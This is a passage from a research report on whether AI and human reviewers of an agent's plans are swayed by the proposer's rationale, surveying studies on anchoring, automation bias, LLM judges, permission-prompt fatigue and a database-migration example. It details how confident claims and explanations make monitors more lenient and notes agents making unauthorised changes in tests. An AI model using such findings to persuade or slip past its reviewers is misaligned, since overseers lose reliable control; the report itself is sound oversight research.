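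However, the models were poor reviewers to begin with. Half of the code in the set was flawed, and between 49% and 55% of the code they flagged was flawed. Models that can hardly tell flawed code from harmless code have almost no d′ to lose, so any cue that changes their verdicts will move their hit and false-alarm rates by similar amounts. The experiment is good evidence that cues change c, but it can't show how they would affect a competent reviewer's d′.

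Whether these shifts are mistakes depends on whether the cue is informative about the code. In this experiment the cues had nothing to do with the code, so the shifts were mistakes. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a model making good use of an alarming cue would inspect the code more closely, which shouldn't produce more false alarms on harmless code. But if an earlier check did find a problem, a flaw is more likely, and a reviewer who can't settle the matter from the code should flag more code, both flawed and harmless. Under signal detection theory, this is the right response when the share of bad cases goes up. In plan review, a failed check taken directly from the test system is a good reason to be stricter.

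The models' reports give more direct evidence of poor reasoning. GPT 5.2 changed nine of its verdicts on flawed code from "safe" to "vulnerable" because of a cue about the author. It identified the real flaw in two cases, was partly right in two more, and described a flaw that wasn't there in the other five. So a reviewer can reject a bad plan for a reason unrelated to its actual fault, which is a good argument for making reviewers name the fault.

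Cues affected detection more when flaws were hard to see. The author's reputation shifted detection by about 17 points for flaws that a model can find only by following values or conditions through the code, and by about 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The database plan overlooks the billing program, which is a flaw of the harder kind.

### Earlier scores and labels

A proposer that reports 95% confidence gives the reviewer a number to start from. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score pulls a judge's score towards it. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

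Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14, while the pass rates of two Llama models barely changed. The effects were much smaller on code reviews than on summaries, stories and factual answers.

Every earlier score in the experiment was a failing one, so it can't show whether a high score, which a confident proposer of a plan would supply, makes a judge more lenient. The prompt also included the attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect. For one story, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had about the same effect on GPT-4.1's scores. Perhaps the model was reacting to being told that the text had failed before.

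Their second experiment is closer to a reviewer checking a proposer. An older classifier had sorted marketing messages into three categories for compliance, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong:

| | Without the earlier label | With the earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 corrected the label | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 repeated the same wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |

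These figures give an estimate of w, the share of cases in which a reviewer accepts the proposer's answer without checking. GPT-4.1 avoided the classifier's mistake in 34.2% of cases without the label and 18.5% with it. If GPT-4.1 accepted the classifier's answer without checking in a share w of cases and judged the rest as before, then 18.5 = (1 − w) × 34.2, and w is about 0.46. The argument for blind review used an invented value of 0.5.

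A related test gave a much lower w. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and attached a random wrong label to each. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of them correctly on its own and switched to the wrong label on 17 of those, so w was about 0.10.

The classifier's real mistakes were probably on harder messages, where GPT-4.1's own judgment was less reliable. A real mistake is also likely more believable than a wrong label picked at random. A company that tests its reviewer with planted mistakes could therefore conclude that the reviewer is independent, then find that it defers much more often to the proposer's real mistakes.

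GPT-4.1 also repeated the classifier's mistake in two-thirds of cases without seeing its label. Hiding the label would have prevented some shared errors here, but most would have happened anyway.

### Judges that resist

Some newer models resisted, though few did so on every test. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Luna, whose d′ rose by 0.50 when it was shown JUPE's plain justifications. Part of that gain can't have come from the reasons, because Luna's d′ also rose by 0.29 when it was shown the generic filler, which contained nothing about the picture. Luck probably contributed too, since this was the largest gain among 14 judges. On a separate set of questions about objects in pictures, Luna showed the usual shift towards acceptance.

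The content of the explanations seems not to have affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts. Its criterion rose by about 0.12 with every kind of supporting explanation and by 0.11 with the filler. This protects it from a misleading rationale, but it would presumably also miss an honest admission.

In the code study, the author's reputation hardly changed the average detection rates of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Shahriar and colleagues found that Claude's average was misleading, because the more impressive author made it miss 12 flaws that it otherwise caught and catch 15 that it otherwise missed. How the researchers described the task also affected both models, with gaps of 11 to 21 points in C and C++ code.

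Claude and GPT 5.2 responded in opposite ways to an explicit earlier verdict. Claude flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed code when the prompt said an earlier analysis had found it vulnerable than when the prompt said it was safe. GPT 5.2 flagged 9 points less, as if it were overcorrecting for the claim.

Model size doesn't explain which judges change their scores when shown a rationale. In the scoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, scores barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but they did change for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Scores dropped the most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than the two models that barely changed.

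Judges might do better if they reasoned more. Cai and colleagues ran theirs at the lowest reasoning setting available, and Tu and colleagues asked for a verdict with no reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, rarely changed its assessment in the earlier study of corrupted rationales. But when Cai and colleagues asked their judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers. None of these studies let a current flagship model such as GPT-6 Astra reason at length.

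Deployed reviewers, such as the first stage of auto mode and the GPT-5.4 reviewer in OpenAI's tests of Codex, don't always get much room to reason. In JUPE, when GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off saw a plain justification, it accepted 8 percentage points more of the wrong answers and rejected only 1 percentage point fewer of the right ones.

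## How a proposed answer sways human reviewers

A person who reviews a plan can be as easy to sway as a language model. One form of this is anchoring, in which the first value someone sees pulls their own judgment towards it. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. They first spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

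Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from a number they are given and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. If that's right, a reviewer who reads that a deletion is safe needs something to keep them adjusting, such as more time or a reward for accuracy. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later proposed that when people consider whether a number might be right, evidence in its favour comes to mind. On their account, extra effort may not help. The reviewer of the database plan would remember that the record counts match and that Friday's backup ran, and would feel surer with each reason. Asking the reviewer why the deletion might be unsafe should help. Both accounts favour having reviewers judge the plan before they see the proposer's verdict.

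Tversky and Kahneman also found that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring. This counts against the simplest version of their account, although payment may not help people who don't know whether to adjust up or down.

Unlike the random number from the wheel of fortune in the anchoring experiment, a competent proposer's verdict is evidence about the plan, so a reviewer could reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Researchers call it automation bias when people accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves, whatever the cause. If the cause is the effort of checking, the remedy is to make checking easier or give mistakes greater consequences for the reviewer.

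### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied w | Implied accuracy alone |
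|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 | 49% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 | 57% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 | 72% |

The last two columns are estimates, and w is again the share of cases in which a reader accepts a suggestion without checking. If the reader's own answers are right with probability a, their accuracy is w + (1 − w)a when the suggestion is right and (1 − w)a when it is wrong, so the difference is w. By these estimates, inexperienced readers accepted the suggestion without checking in more than half of cases, and even very experienced readers did so in over a third.

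The estimates assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. The study can't confirm this, because the readers always saw a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice. A real system would probably be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, which might make its users less suspicious.

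*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulging blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the unchanged figure for very experienced readers is weak evidence that experience prevents this bias.

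An AI system can also mislead a reader by failing to flag a problem. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked a case as clear. Readers also looked less at these cases, which fits stopping the search early better than searching hard and finding only supporting evidence. In the database example, a reviewer who reads that no program uses the old server may never open the connection log.

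### Explanations that don't expose the mistake

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, lists safeguards that Dratsch suggested, including showing how confident the system is and teaching users about its reasoning. Advocates of informed review suggest something similar, and researchers have tested versions of it.

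Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from patient descriptions, including chest X-rays, whether acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some of them from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

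| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost or made the loss slightly worse. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations showed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

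This is a problem for the argument that a proposer's admissions will alert the reviewer, because the reviewer has to recognise them as admissions. For example, a note that the proposer checked one week of logs helps only a reviewer who realises that some programs run once a month. But the clinicians saw highlighted images, and a plain sentence might be easier to understand.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested AI explanations on 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much more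 accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look helpful.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On beer reviews, one of their three tasks, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

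On the beer reviews and the logic questions, seeing an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, most of the change was in the criterion c, as it was for most of the language-model judges. The logic questions are the most like plan review, because the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every answer, right or wrong.

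The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. The researchers also tested an AI that gave reasons for its top two answers when its confidence was low. People became less likely to agree with it on those questions, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves to benefit from doubting the AI.

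### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. People therefore have little to gain from reading them carefully.

In a simple version of their idea, a reviewer will check a plan when q × L > k. Here q is the chance the reviewer gives that the plan is bad, L is how much the reviewer would lose by approving a bad plan, and k is the effort of checking. Suppose the database reviewer thinks q is 1% and expects that approving a bad plan would lead to 40 hours of repairs. Checking is then worth up to 24 minutes of the reviewer's time. The reviewer won't spend three hours searching a year of connection logs, but will spend two minutes on a line that the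 proposer points out.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 people to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Checking whether a path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. In further experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow, and people also relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

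Payment reduced over-reliance on AI but not the anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman found, which suggests that the two differ. The effect of payment also suggests that a reviewer who loses nothing if a database is lost will check less than its owner would want.

A maze is close to the best case for explanations, however, because the path contains everything needed to judge the answer, and every wrong path has a visible fault. A rationale for a plan can make it easy to check facts that don't settle whether the plan is sound. The reviewer can confirm in a minute that the record counts match, as the proposer said, and approve the deletion without learning anything about the billing program.

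Later work mostly supports the idea that the effort of checking matters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either alone, because the explanations don't help people verify the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias increases as suggestions become harder to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the evidence on explanations and reliance conflicting, and suggests that explaining why a model is uncertain might help. In the database example, such an explanation could be "I looked at only one week of logs", which would also tell the reviewer where to look.

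### Doctors and language models

Most of those experiments used AI that predates today's language models, and few of its explanations resembled an argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its step-by-step reasoning. The trial is recent, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

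| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

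The radiologists who read the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and override GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who read the reasoning did follow wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone.

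Part of the gain came from GPT-4, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this excluded many cases where AI advice could make a difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right did find a benefit from the reasoning. If that holds up, the reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept right diagnoses without making them accept more wrong ones, which is a gain in d′. But GPT-4 gave only four wrong diagnoses when it reasoned step by step, too few to be confident about how radiologists respond to its mistakes.

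The list of five possibilities did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. Proposers often list the alternatives they considered, which could have the same effect. If the database plan offers a choice between deleting the old copy on Sunday, in a week or in a month, the reviewer may compare the dates and forget to ask whether the user wanted the copy deleted at all.

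Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A reviewer who ignored good advice like this would also ignore a proposer's warning about the billing program.

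Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring about copying. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA and others didn't. The researchers did little better than chance at telling the two groups' notes apart. They call this compelling evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't show whether physicians would have caught a wrong assessment, which is what matters for plan review.

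### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 study measured whether people catch a dangerous action when an AI agent asks for permission. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier. The full breakdown follows from the totals that it published:

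| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers' misses and the classifier's were almost independent (ρ of about 0.09), but this helped little because the testers caught so few commands. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. The classifier needs a better second check because, as Willison points out, it would still let 11% of these commands through.

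Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work.

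The test conditions could have biased the results in either direction. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study measured. They also weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would matter little to them, and Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict less checking in that situation. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study when it announced that it was making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

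In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the 3% they refuse is a rough false-rejection rate, the testers' 13.6% gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −1.5. These reviewers are very lenient and poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The estimate combines two groups of people. Some of the refused requests were also presumably bad, which would make the true d′ somewhat higher.

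Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of decisions they face. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users behave very differently when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. Plans come up less often than permission requests and cover more of the work, so users may consider them worth reading. The rejection rate is encouraging for plan review, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users would catch, because nobody planted any to find out. Users might also reject a harmless plan because they want the work done another way.

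The study didn't vary whether testers saw the agent's reasons, so it can't show whether those reasons would have helped them notice the danger or made them approve even more often. To separate persuasion from fatigue, researchers would have to vary both whether testers see the reasons and how many requests come before the dangerous one.

The two problems also need different remedies. Suppose the agent in the database example asks for permission at every step, and the request to delete the old copy arrives on Sunday night after 50 others. If the agent asked about the deletion separately on Friday, the reviewer would still be paying attention. However, a convincing but mistaken assurance that no program uses the old server anymore could mislead them just as easily.

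## What reviewers miss when the rationale is withheld

Withholding the rationale keeps mistaken assurances from misleading the reviewer, but it also removes information that would have helped. The table shows what the proposer of the database plan might put in its rationale, and the mistake a reviewer could make without that information.

| What a rationale can carry | In the database example | Likely mistake without it |
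|---|---|---|
| The goal of a step | Blocking changes stops records from changing during the copy | Wrong rejection, because the block looks like a pointless outage |
| A rejected alternative | Copying while customers keep working would avoid the outage, but the old server can't do it | Wrong rejection, because the reviewer asks for the impossible version |
| The source of a value | The plan allows six hours for the copy | Wrong rejection if the figure came from a rehearsal but looks arbitrary, wrong approval if it was a guess but looks precise |
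| An assumption | Every program that needs the database connected during the week of logs that the proposer read | Wrong approval of the deletion |
| A known risk | The new server has never handled a normal weekday | Wrong approval of the deletion, which happens the night before the first real test |
| A condition for stopping | If the copy isn't finished by 6 a.m. on Saturday, give up and lift the block | Wrong rejection if only the rationale mentions it, wrong approval if the reviewer assumes it exists |

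Reviewers who don't see the rationale tend to reject sound plans because an odd step is unexplained, and to approve flawed ones because they don't see the AI's doubts. When the plan is to delete stored data, withholding the doubts is much worse, since a wrong deletion does far more harm than paying for another month of storage.

Some of these losses are easy to avoid. A stopping condition changes what the agent will do, so it belongs in the plan, where a blind reviewer would see it. The proposer could also label each value with its source, as in "six hours (timed on Wednesday)", and the reviewer could check the label against the record of the rehearsal.

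Withholding a rationale hides only what the proposer wrote down, which may not be much. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, read the messages, discussions and comments connected with 63 changes to five open-source programs. They found the goal of the change in 61 cases, the need for it in 34, rejected alternatives in 9, side effects in 2, and constraints in none. These writers were human, and a language model would probably include more if its instructions asked for each item. But if AI proposers write like these programmers, withholding their rationales mostly hides the goals of their plans from reviewers.

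The reasons also often appeared outside the author's message. In one case, the author wrote only that the change dropped support for a network feature, but separate bug reports explained that the feature could crash programs on some Android phones. A reviewer who could read those reports wouldn't need the author's explanation.

Human reviewers look for such reasons. In the interviews in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), one participant said the first thing he checks is whether he understands what the author wants, and many opened the original request in the company's issue tracker. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists missing rationale among the frequent causes of confusion. When professional developers reviewed scientists' code for the *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), they didn't know the scientists' intentions and couldn't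 run the code, so they had to make assumptions. These studies are good evidence that reviewers want to know the rationale, but none of them measured how many more mistakes reviewers make without it.

### A test with single commands

No published experiment seems to have compared how reviewers judge whole plans with and without seeing the proposer's stated intent. The closest is *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested single commands. It used 96 of the deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling jobs or restarting services, on which Ji and colleagues had tested auto mode. A strong model proposed commands, and a small model approved or declined each one.

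The blind reviewer saw the user's messages, the earlier commands and the proposed command. The other reviewer also saw a short statement of the proposer's goal, along with the user's words that the proposer quoted as permission. A program checked that each quotation was genuine. Many of the original runs stopped with a question about the term the requests used for the target system, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sentence explaining the term.

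| Runs out of 96 | Blind reviewer | Reviewer who also saw the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests: changed something unauthorised | 10 | 2 |
| Original requests: finished the task safely | 10 | 7 |
| Clarified requests: changed something unauthorised | 25 | 18 |
| Clarified requests: finished the task safely | 32 | 19 |

Seeing the goal made the reviewer stricter, whereas explanations made most of the JUPE judges more lenient. On the clarified requests, the informed reviewer declined 154 commands and the blind reviewer declined 89. The informed reviewer doesn't seem to have been better at spotting bad commands, since 18 of its 37 runs that changed anything made an unauthorised change, compared with 25 of 58 under the blind reviewer. The drop from 25 unauthorised runs to 18 could also easily be chance (p = 0.14).

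The stricter behaviour may not come from the goal itself. The reviewer who saw the goal was also told to decline any command that didn't match it, and was the only one with the checked quotations. After a refusal, the proposer tried something else, so the two reviewers soon faced different commands. Each request ran once per reviewer.

The goals probably didn't help because the mistakes came from ambiguous phrases such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The proposer sometimes misidentified those jobs, and its goal repeated the mistake. The system records which jobs belong to the user, but neither reviewer could check it.

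Only the user can settle some ambiguities. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent checks a plan for unresolved choices with serious consequences before carrying it out. The agent asks the user about these choices before starting any work that depends on the answer. For the database plan, it would ask whether "move" includes deleting the original.

Wang and colleagues also tried a design that makes wrong rejections less harmful. The small model read the stated goal and wrote the command itself, so it could carry out only the part the user had requested. When the proposer added work that nobody had requested, this design still completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 when the reviewer could only accept or refuse the whole command. The design didn't reduce unauthorised actions, because the small model still couldn't see the system.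 These results are another reason to decide on the deletion separately from the move.

### When the reviewer lacks the facts

If missing facts cause many of the mistakes, it matters how much a reviewer improves when it gets them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this on language-model judges for the company Hosho in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They use "blind" differently from this report. Their blind judge lacked the material that an answer had to respect, such as the article behind a summary, while their informed judge had it. Neither judge saw an argument from the answer's author.

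In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three relevant passages and answered that they didn't settle the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price per square foot.

The judges' balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items they flag and the share of sound items they leave alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 factual claims, the best of three judges scored 0.587 without the source document, and the worst scored 0.775 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source the three judges' scores were within 0.022 of each other. In the database example, a more capable reviewer would probably still miss the billing program if nothing it received mentioned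 the program.

When the judge of news summaries couldn't see the article, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the sound ones, which works out to a d′ of about 0.6. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%, a d′ of about 1.5. Plain justifications raised the average d′ of the JUPE judges by only 0.04. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that facts help reviewers tell good work from bad far more than arguments do.

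When the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per sound answer instead of 3.36, which missed the standard the team had set in advance. With a wrong document of the same length, it raised 20.9 false alarms, compared with 12.4 when it had no document.

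For the database plan, this suggests giving the reviewer a few relevant lines of the connection log instead of a year of it. But someone has to choose the lines, and a search for facts that resemble those in the plan could miss a billing program the plan never mentions.

An example of a good answer can also mislead a judge. When the judge saw a correct reference summary beside the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, because it flagged many sound sentences that the reference didn't contain. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. But there are many good ways to move a database, so a reviewer who is shown one good plan as a standard may reject another just because it differs.

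### Acting on a poorly informed verdict

A rejected plan usually goes back to the proposer with the reviewer's reasons, as it does in Codex, so a wrong rejection can make a good plan worse. Kumar and colleagues measured this with 1,080 responses that had to meet 1,664 requirements, such as limits on length or format. The model that wrote each response revised it once, and a program counted the requirements met. Before the revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements.

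| What the model received before revising | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge who saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge who also saw the requirements | 88% |
| The checking program's own list of unmet requirements | 90% |

When the model revised in response to the blind judge's complaints, it fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When simply told to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. On a subset of 300 responses, three rounds of blind complaints lowered the share from 85% to 68%.

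This blind judge is an extreme case, since a reviewer of plans would normally see the user's request. In a follow-up test, the judge saw the request without its formal requirements, and the share still fell by 8 points. On factual questions, the judge saw the question but not the supporting material, and its complaints lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%. But a bare instruction to revise lowered it to 74%, so the complaints may have done no extra harm there.

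In the database example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the copy takes six hours might complain about the outage. An obliging proposer could then remove the block on changes and lose every order that arrives during the copy. Telling the reviewer how long the copy takes would prevent this.

The main contrast between judges with and without the source is convincing because it appeared with several judges and several datasets. The theory behind it did less well, since only 32 of the 81 predictions the team wrote down and then tested met the standard it had set. Those records were private, so outsiders can't confirm when the team wrote them.

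Advocates of blind review can accept all these results, because the experiments withheld facts from the judge and then supplied them, but did not test the effect of supplying the author's reasons. The results support showing the reviewer the request, the logs and the constraints, but not the proposer's case for the plan.

### Reviewers who look things up

The reviewer can also collect the facts itself, instead of reading only the bare steps or relying on the proposer's account. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built such a reviewer for code. Most earlier systems read only the lines that a change added or removed, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. That is fast, but the reviewer often can't see how the change affects the rest of the program. When GPT-5 could search the whole repository (all of a project's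 files) and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

OpenAI tested repository access and code execution together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But the result fits the Hosho study, and the same explanation applies to the database plan. A reviewer who could search the company's programs for the old server's address would find the billing program even if the proposer had missed it.

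Giving a reviewer more material in advance doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench*, by the independent researcher Kumar (2026), tested eight models on 350 proposed code changes. All eight did better with a short prompt containing the change and a summary than with a longer one that added information about tests and behaviour. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well with the single most relevant file as with ideal context, while some other models' scores varied more with the number of files. The error analysis in *AACR-Bench* (2026) attributes errors to poor automatic retrieval, which often supplied irrelevant code, and suggests that reviewers do better when they search for what they need.

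Searching also helps with commands that can't be understood on their own. The company Cursor makes a coding agent with its own automatic reviewer, also called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the example of "python script.py", which runs whatever the file contains and so could be harmless or destructive. Cursor's reviewer can open the file and search the project before it decides, and it judges the action against what the user asked for. The same ability would settle the case Wu and colleagues describe, where the same command deleted different things depending on a file in each folder.

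The Cursor reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and tells the agent why, and the agent often finds a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of conversations in this mode interrupt the user. These figures show that the reviewer is convenient, but not how many dangerous actions it approves, because Cursor's account gives no miss rate.

A reviewer that investigates still has weaknesses. The files it opens may contain instructions planted by an outsider, which is why Anthropic keeps tool results away from auto mode's classifier. A reviewer may also fail to use its access, and OpenAI's Codex reviewer rarely uses it. Advocates of informed review also point out that some facts aren't in any file.

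Investigation takes time too, though perhaps not much. When Trębacz and colleagues gave their code reviewer only a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it still found a large share of the serious problems that people had confirmed. But as they reduced its computation, its performance dropped faster on code written by models than on code written by people. If the same is true of plans, companies should be reluctant to cut back on reviewing AI-written ones.

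### Claims to check and claims to believe

The proposer can tell the reviewer where to look, which saves much of the searching. This works for claims that the reviewer can check against evidence, but the reviewer can only believe or ignore the other claims in a rationale.

| Claim in the rationale | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| "Friday's backup finished" | The backup log or, better, a trial restoration of some records |
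| "No program still uses the old server" | Connection logs for a period long enough to include rare programs |
| "The user won't miss the old copy" | The user's answer, so it is only a belief until someone asks |
| "I carefully weighed keeping the old copy" | Nothing that the reviewer can see |
| "95% sure that no records will be lost" | Nothing about this plan, although a record of earlier estimates and outcomes would show whether to trust such figures |

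The reviewer can test the first two claims quickly if the proposer cites the log line or search result that supports each one. Such a citation is a simple form of what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that makes an answer easier to confirm than to find. The path drawn through the maze in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues served the same purpose, because a wrong path visibly crossed a wall.

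A program can confirm that a cited line exists and is quoted correctly. The reviewer then decides whether the line supports the claim and whether the claim matters for the approval. The program's check can be very reliable. In the tests where the proposer added unrequested work, Wang and colleagues had put an extra sentence in the proposer's copy of the user's message, and the checking code rejected all 72 submissions that quoted it as the user's words.

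The other two steps need judgment. "Move the customer database to the new server this weekend" is a real quotation, but the proposer could cite it as permission for the deletion. A citation can also be accurate but selective, like a week of connection logs in which the billing program doesn't appear. The proposer should therefore cite the search and the dates it covered along with the result, so the reviewer can see that the search was too short.

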